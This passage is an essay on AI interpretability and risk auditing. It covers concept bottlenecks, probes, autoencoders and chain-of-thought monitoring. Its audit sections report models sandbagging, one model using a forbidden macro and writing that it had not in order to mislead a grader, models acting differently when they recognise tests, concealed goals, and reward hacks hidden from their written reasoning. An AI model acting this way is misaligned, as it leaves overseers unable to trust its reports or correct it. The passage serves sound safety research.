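Readable models are harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or token means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain each decision by showing similar parts of training pictures, and they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But no one has built a readable model that can do what a leading language model does.

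The argument is therefore strong for credit scoring and much weaker for chatbots. Companies also have financial reasons to avoid interpretable models, since good ones are expensive to build because they take expert work, and a secret model may earn more. Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A bank could do this cheaply, and without the comparison it may never learn whether an interpretable model would have been just as accurate.

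### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck is a design meant to make a neural network's predictions easier to understand by splitting the work into two steps. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays, among other images. The first part of the network uses the X-ray to estimate named concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second part uses only those estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who thinks the network has wrongly detected a bone spur can set that concept to zero and see how the prediction changes.

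Training needs X-rays for which people have recorded both the concepts and the severity. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training tries to reduce it. A concept bottleneck has two:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss compares the estimated concepts with the recorded ones, and the prediction loss does the same for the severity. The developer chooses λ to set how much weight the concepts get during training.

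Training both parts together allows a problem called leakage. Concept estimates are usually probabilities, so a network can output 0.91 or 0.93 for bone spurs, and a doctor would read both as "yes". If the second part learns to treat these values differently, the first can use the decimals to pass on other information, such as the patient's likely age. The prediction improves, but the stated concepts no longer fully explain it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing the "sports" value would have the effect the explanation implies, but the label would be misleading.

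Developers can prevent most leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding each concept to yes or no. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this makes the models much less accurate. The lost accuracy must have come from the leaked information or from useful detail that rounding removes. Hybrid designs recover some of it by letting unnamed information bypass the concepts through a side channel, so the concepts explain only part of each prediction.

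Cagliyan and colleagues instead use text as the bottleneck. One model describes a picture in words, a program deletes any words that give away the answer, and a second model classifies the picture from the description alone. They call this design leakage-free by construction, and it does stop the second model from influencing what the first one writes. But the description doesn't show which words decided the result. To find those, the team deletes phrases and measures the effect, which is a post-hoc method.

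### How Steerling-8B got its concepts

Guide Labs, a startup, applied the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it described in August 2026. Madsen and colleagues work at the company, which sells this approach and so has an interest in showing that making a model readable has few drawbacks.

A bottleneck for general text needs far more concepts than people could label by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work:

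1. A language model read 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million short passages, and gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags. After removing duplicates, the team had 14 million different tags.
2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and the team merged those that meant nearly the same. With a few extra labels for tone and similar features, this left 33,732 concepts.
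3. A smaller model learned to apply the concepts and labelled the training text, about 11 billion passages.

The company checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine annotators looked at the words most typical of 100 concepts, without seeing the names, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses. They judged 17% to be incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, people rated possible names without knowing who had written them. On average, the language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people scored 3.50. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just inventing fluent names, though 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the list. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. Another language model rated their relevance to passages outside the labelling model's training set at only 2.94 out of 5.

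Most of the concepts are topics, such as state elections or gradient descent. Only about eight labels concern AI alignment. An explanation from Steerling-8B is therefore more likely to show what an answer is about than why the model gave it.

### Breaking down a score

A language model gives every possible token a score and tends to choose tokens with high scores. Just before this step, an ordinary model has reduced everything it has computed about the text to a list of numbers, h. It gets the score for token y by multiplying h with that token's own list of numbers, W_y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

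h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept i has a fixed list of numbers Kᵢ, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects that concept. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model developed for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

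Suppose the model is filling the gap in "the patient took an ___" and "aspirin" scores 9.0. That score might be the sum of 3.0 from a concept called "heart disease", 2.5 from "pain relief", 2.5 from unnamed concepts and 1.0 from the residual. Removing "pain relief" from the sum would lower the score by exactly 2.5. To keep the list short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

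Guide Labs emphasises that this breakdown is exact, but it would be exact even if every concept were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues concede that with a large residual the breakdown would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The breakdown also covers only the final step. The 32 layers of computation that determine whether "pain relief" is present are as hard to interpret as in any other model, and the company does not claim otherwise.

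Four losses shape the concept layer. One rewards correct text, and another rewards detecting the labelled concepts. The third trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and the fourth discourages them from duplicating the named ones. The labels apply to whole passages, so detecting a concept at any token counts as detecting it in the passage. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.5 at each of three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875.

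To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels during pretraining. It phased this out in later training because no correct labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training the model to predict text could add extra information to the named concepts. None of the company's four interpretability measures directly tests for this.

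### Tracing inputs and training data

Steerling-8B can also indicate which words in the prompt mattered. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Because it has trained on many texts with hidden tokens, a hidden token is a natural stand-in for a missing word. The method gradually changes each word in the prompt from "hidden" to its real value and adds up the effect on the score. This is a clear improvement on replacing words with zeros. But Madsen and colleagues go too far in saying that the whole path from hidden to real was part of training, since the model saw hidden and visible words but no blends of the two.

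To link an answer to training data, the system searches the 11 billion passages for those most similar to the answer. The company acknowledges that this doesn't show that a passage influenced the answer. A similar passage might have had no effect, and the search could miss a dissimilar one that mattered a lot. An author could use the search to find likely sources of an answer, but not to prove that the model had learned from her book.

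Developers can also steer a model by adding or removing a concept while it writes. Steering towards a concept produced more text about it than describing it in the prompt did, but the text was less fluent. On a combined score out of 2, steering reached 1.148, compared with 1.156 for simple prompting of an earlier version. Steering may be more useful for suppressing a topic, because users can't undo it with a cleverly worded request as long as the company controls the model.

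### What readability cost

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. It grows more slowly than the rest of the model, so Guide Labs expects its share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

The loss in performance is harder to determine. On seven standard tests, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six older open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. It scored about 11% below their average, although most of them had used far more computing power. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, about 26% below the comparison models' average. Guide Labs didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer, so these comparisons can't separate the loss caused by the layer from the effects of less training and different data.

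For a better comparison, the company trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer barely changed how quickly prediction improved with more computing power. If anything, the models with the layer improved slightly faster, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest ones starting at a disadvantage, because the layer can take up 89% of a tiny model. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the trend.

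Larger models in these experiments also did better on all four interpretability measures. This is the company's most interesting result, since it suggests that models need not become harder to interpret as they grow. But the company has tested the approach only up to 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Even at 8 billion, the results were mixed, because instruction training nearly doubled the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts.

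The main weakness is how much of the output the named concepts leave unexplained. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 89% of the finished model's output, measured by the size of their contributions, and that the residual accounts for the rest. The 89% includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so a person could read off at most that share. Someone could study the unnamed concepts and name them later, but that would be a post-hoc explanation.

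The company tried removing the residual in a smaller model. Concepts then accounted for 100% of the output by definition, but the score on one common-sense test fell from about 36% to 31%. Hybrid bottlenecks face the same trade-off, because the model predicts better when some information can bypass the concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of studying models' internals. A neat list of named concepts could easily encourage that false confidence.

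### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

OpenAI has tried to make a model's computation readable. In an ordinary language model, almost every unit connects to many others and may take part in many unrelated tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained so that most of the weights on these connections are zero. In the sparsest model, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

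Researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the model accurate. The units that remained formed a circuit, with about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the units in a circuit made the model much worse at that task, which showed that the model was using them.

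The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the text, a later part of the model copies the type from the opening mark.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would lower the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused this mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a previously unknown failure is much better evidence of understanding than giving an explanation that sounds right.

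*Weight-sparse transformers* gives a fuller explanation than Guide Labs, but of much simpler behaviour. The researchers chose tasks that looked easy, and each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of work. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and say that weight-sparse models are very inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that people can explain many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models, but this doesn't make the models more capable.

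OpenAI's team therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between them, hoping to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. That would bring the work closer to examining the internals of models companies already use, which doesn't require a new design.

### What lenders must explain

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually based its decision on, and Regulation B has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain.

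The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, the court ruled in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. The company must describe, in terms people can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh the claim.

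Two newer EU laws add to this. A revised directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them. This right will probably have little effect on credit scoring before December 2027, when the Act's main high-risk rules begin to apply.

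None of these laws requires a model that is interpretable by design, but the design affects how easily a lender can comply:

| Design | Specific reasons for a US refusal | Explanation of an automated decision in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes, from the points | Yes, if the lender puts the reasons in plain words |
| Opaque model with post-hoc explanation | Only if the method finds the real main reasons | Possibly, since rerunning the model shows what would have changed the result |
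| Concept bottleneck | Only if the concepts are specific and leakage is small | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| Steerling-8B | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Steerling-8B does badly here because its concepts describe text. If it read Ana's file and recommended a refusal, the breakdown might list "household debt" as a major contributor, but the lender still wouldn't know whether her debts were too high or the file just mentioned debt a lot. OpenAI's sparse models are research tools for simple coding tasks and couldn't assess an applicant.

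A lender could use a language model only to find facts in Ana's documents, such as her income and late payments, and make the decision with a scorecard. The language model might still misread a bank statement, but Ana could check and correct the facts it extracted.

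## Using a model's internals and written reasoning to find risks

Spotting that the bank's scorecard rewarded blank answers is an example of risk identification, which means looking for dangerous tendencies in a model before release or while people are using it. Someone explaining a decision works back from an output to its cause, but people looking for risks often have no bad output to start from, because the model may misbehave only in situations that nobody has tried.

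Developers mostly look for risks by testing a model's behaviour. But a test can miss a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. So developers also study the numbers inside the model, the data it learned from and the reasoning it writes before answering.

### What a probe can and can't show

While a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers to tell whether some kind of content or behaviour is present. To build one that detects deliberately false answers, a developer could:

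1. Collect 1,000 true answers from the model and 1,000 false ones that it gave on instruction.
2. Record the activations h at one layer for every answer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) close to 1 for the false answers and close to 0 for the true ones.
4. Test the probe on new answers, preferably about other subjects.

A probe like this takes hardly any computing power to run, so companies also build probes into filters that check live requests.

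An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a handwritten loan application may contain clues to the applicant's age even if the loan officer never considers age. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the late 2010s used probes to look for grammatical categories and sentence length in a layer's activations, and stress that such findings need careful interpretation. The probe may also have learned the wrong thing, such as the length of the answers if the false ones in step 1 were shorter than the true ones.

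Researchers can check a probe's results in two ways. They can train the same kind of probe on random labels, and if it does almost as well, the original probe's accuracy is poor evidence about the model. They can also delete the information the probe detected from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using that information at that layer.

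Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested probes against people who were trying to defeat them. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers and classified only one of the five models correctly. Its probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also set off false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding which readings to trust.

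With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right. Training on a single correct answer brought both sandbagging models back to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. A developer can therefore use this kind of training to measure what a model can do, even without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for now, but warn that their sandbaggers, which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

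### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a developer thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features without a list of concepts. A feature is a pattern that, unlike most of the model's individual units, often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, each a list of numbers as long as h, and approximates the activations as

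h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each a is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant. Training keeps the approximation close while pushing nearly all the strengths to zero, so each token has only a few active features. For a token in a court report, these might include features for legal vocabulary and for quotations. The features have no names at first, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and work out what they have in common.

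Unlike the concepts built into Steerling-8B, these features come from a separate tool and may not match the steps of the model's own computation. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A concept can split into several narrower features. A narrow feature can also absorb cases that belong to a broader one, so a feature for cities might fail to activate on "Paris" because a feature for Paris activates instead. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. An investigator who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

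### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic has developed a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of what the activations contained. The researchers measure this as

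fraction explained = 1 − reconstruction error / variance of the activations.

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To check whether the descriptions captured something the model used, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the researchers changed the model's activations and saw the effect on its output.

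The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several tokens. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the method also takes too much computation to use on every token of a long conversation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each one it examines.

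### Tracing a tendency to its training data

Training-data attribution means identifying the documents that gave a model some tendency or led to a particular output. The simplest approach is text matching, which searches the training data for passages that also appear word for word in the output. A match is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the document influenced the output. Steerling-8B's search for similar passages has the same limitation.

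Influence methods instead estimate how the output would have changed if a document had not been in the training data. Since retraining the model without each document would cost too much, a method called TracIn uses saved copies of the model from different stages of training. For each copy t, it calculates the change in the parameters that would make document z more probable, gₜ(z), and does the same for the output y. It then estimates

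influence of z on y = Σ ηₜ · [gₜ(z) · gₜ(y)],

where ηₜ is the size of the training steps at that stage. If the two changes point in the same direction, learning the document also made the output more likely. Each change contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so even this is expensive for a large model. The result is still an estimate, and a company that wants to be sure has to remove the suspicious documents and train again.

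### Findings from audits before release

Developers publish their pre-release findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, internal evidence helped Anthropic find a mistake in its training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The word "vodka" in one prompt did not seem to cause the model's Russian answer. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

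Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of the fine-tuning data was faulty because someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but the researchers used them to decide what to search for.

In another case, internal evidence made a finding look less serious. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose correct answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a lie about the tool's result. The internal evidence suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. A second method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this account. References to deception appeared only when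 the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro (a stored set of commands), but it used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had not. Nothing in its written output explained the line. According to descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

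Anthropic also uses these descriptions to estimate how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The descriptions showed signs of this in 16% of trials in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a standard programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figures changed as expected when researchers made tests more realistic or strengthened the relevant activations. But they are not reliable as absolute rates, because on one test the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed.

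The problem seems to be growing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, an investigator using internal tools found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. This omission matters because a test overstates a model's safety only if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. Anthropic could investigate by suppressing the relevant activations, as it did in its audit of Opus 4.6, and comparing the model's behaviour with and without the suppression.

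### Anthropic's auditing experiment

In all these cases, researchers were investigating behaviour that someone had already noticed or looking for a particular kind of awareness. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden goal without knowing what it was. It trained the model on documents about a fictional study of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. To succeed, investigators had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits.

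*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. This is weaker support for internal tools than it sounds, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data. The team without those samples failed, and outside auditors rarely get such access.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent with chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals succeeded 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and combining findings from many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the fictional study, but not with one trained on other data. The autoencoder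 may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the test again without access to the training data. Agents that could read written descriptions of the model's activations found the hidden goal 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. This is an advance because the clue came from inside the model, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. A version of the tool for a later layer revealed individual biases but not their common cause, and an auditor would not know in advance which layer to read.

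*AuditBench* covers a wider range of behaviour. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and have learned not to admit them. An AI agent investigates a model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

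| Experiment | Investigators and access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Four human teams, one without training data | 3 of 4 |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Single AI agents with chat, data analysis and internal tools | 13% |
| The same | Many agents with combined findings | 42% |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI agents with sentence descriptions, no training data | 12–15% |
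| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agents with chat only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agents with chat and varied text openings | 58.0% |

The last two rows involve easier targets, since some of the tendencies show up in ordinary conversation. Internal tools helped on some models. A sparse autoencoder raised the success rate for uncovering a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, although two ways of varying the prompts reached 15 in 16. Overall, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit. On models trained with example conversations and then penalised for confessing, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored a useful tool, or followed its misleading results instead of exploring for themselves.

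### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is much easier than interpreting activations. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only actions and final answers in almost every setting studied. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

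Written reasoning can be informative because a model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, or because it may tend to disclose what it is doing even when it doesn't need to. Developers can weaken both the need and the tendency by building models that do more of the work internally or by training a model in ways that change what it writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore calls the evidence potentially fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

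Google measured one such effect for the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google tracked reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. In a small experimental run where training put pressure on the content of the reasoning, the share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure, the amount of language about hacking in the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

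Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, even without any attempt to hide it. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training a model on mathematical reasoning rewritten in different styles gave it broader control over what it wrote and made it harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitoring also became harder when the training reward poorly matched what the developer wanted.

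Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning C for its mutual information with the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) measures how uncertain a reader is about the output before seeing the reasoning, and H(Y | C) measures how uncertain the reader is afterwards. The larger the difference, the more the reasoning helps the reader predict the output. This training improved three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But reasoning can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. For example, a chain of thought that ends "so I recommend product A" predicts the recommendation perfectly, even if it omits that the model favours A's maker.

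OpenAI has become less optimistic over the past year. In December 2025 it found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In March 2026 it welcomed the finding that models had trouble controlling their chains of thought. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better at controlling them. Wang and colleagues also found that models with better pretraining, and some with new designs, can do more without written reasoning.

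These results don't strictly contradict the December ones, because the newer study measured models' ability to reason silently and to control their written reasoning, not how often monitors miss something. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but still expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This trend is awkward for developers because better pretraining is one of the main ways they improve models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise found, in tests before release, that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening.

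### Does understanding a model make it safer?

The case for relying on internal evidence becomes stronger as written reasoning becomes less informative. A deceptive model could pass every behavioural test and write innocent-looking reasoning while its activations still showed signs of deception. Barez and colleagues accept much of this case, arguing that ordinary safety training and behavioural tests are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. But they consider it unclear whether current methods for studying internals can deal with those failures, and they treat these methods as one approach among many.

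The auditing experiments support their caution. Tools that examine a model's internals are useful for suggesting what to investigate, because a developer can check a suspicion by other means, as Anthropic did with the mistranslated training data. They provide much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a probe finds no deception, the model may be honest, the probe may have learned the wrong pattern, or the investigator may have read the wrong layer. Nobody knows how often these tools miss a real danger in a leading model, because nobody has a full list of such a model's dangers to check the results against. In *AuditBench*, researchers know what the tools should find only because they planted the tendencies themselves, and tendencies planted by a little extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

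Barez and colleagues discuss other risks besides false confidence. A method that works in the laboratory may fail in use, and attackers may exploit what researchers learn about a model's internals. Work on internals also takes money and skilled staff away from other safety measures. A company with a small auditing budget would probably do better to start with varied prompts written by a second model, then use tools that examine model internals to investigate whatever looks odd.

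## Whether explanations help the people who read them

Auditors who examine a model before release have the time and skill to follow up on what they find, but most explanations go to people such as doctors and loan officers, who have other cases waiting. Showing them the reasons for an output is meant to help them notice when it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to let clinicians review a model's reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

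An explanation helps its reader only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what really produced the output. The reader must also understand it, be able to tell a bad reason from a good one, and be free to overrule the model.

### Measuring overreliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on a model beyond what its abilities justify, either by accepting wrong outputs or by letting it make decisions it shouldn't. Overreliance is a behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust, which is an attitude, can't measure it. A busy doctor, for example, may distrust a model and still accept its answer to save time.

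The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that people accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains that this can't distinguish someone the model misled from someone who would have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them change their minds.

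Suppose a model gets 40 yes-or-no questions wrong. Before seeing its advice, a doctor answers 30 of them correctly and 10 incorrectly. After seeing it, she changes 10 of her correct answers, so she ends up agreeing with the model on 20. By the simple measure, she accepted half of the wrong advice, although 10 of those 20 answers were already wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct first answers that she kept, which is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when she starts out wrong and the model is right. Someone who never listens to the model scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

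In 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided before they saw the advice. Deciding first is known to reduce overreliance, so these experiments probably understate how often people follow wrong advice from products that show the answer immediately. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers instead of specialists.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

When LIME or SHAP alters a loan application to explain a refusal, some of the altered versions look odd, such as one from a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A lender that wanted to illegally refuse one ethnic group could train a classifier to recognise the odd applications, then judge those by income and real applicants by ethnicity. The explanation would be based mostly on decisions about altered applications, so it would give income as the reason for the refusal, and a loan officer reading it would find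 nothing wrong.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this trick in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using models that judged real people by race while the explanations pointed to harmless variables. An auditor could still catch the lender by comparing refusal rates for real applicants who have similar finances but belong to different groups.

Explanations can also mislead when nobody intends it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might show a husky as for why it might show a flute. Some methods that highlight parts of an image produced similar pictures even after researchers had randomised the model's parameters, so the highlighting revealed little about what the model had learned. An explanation can also suggest that a criminal justice model uses race when it probably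 uses age, because the two are correlated in the data. Readers usually can't detect these problems from the explanation itself.

### The clinician study

Even an explanation that exposes a model's mistake may not help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

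Each clinician first judged two cases without a model, then six with one. In three of the six, the model was reasonably accurate. In the other three, the researchers had biased it, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model.

| Diagnostic accuracy | Without explanation | With explanation |
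|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | (not applicable) |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the sound model's benefit, and explanations barely reduced that harm. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest improvement is possible. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no model.

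The heatmaps did contain a warning, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan. But clinicians could use it only if they realised that a bright patch over bone meant the model was basing its answer on the patient's age. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the answer but not why, and people tend to fill in a sensible reason themselves.

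A smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy on 25 brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Written explanations are easier to understand than heatmaps, but they can also be more persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed a model more often when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, which may be why overall accuracy barely changed. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but its result fits earlier research, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, in which people trusted empty placebo explanations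 about as much as real ones.

### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

A person who can't judge a model's reasons may still be able to check its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

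One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read why the model was more or less certain. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. Everyone could click to read the two documents the model had used.

| Group | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
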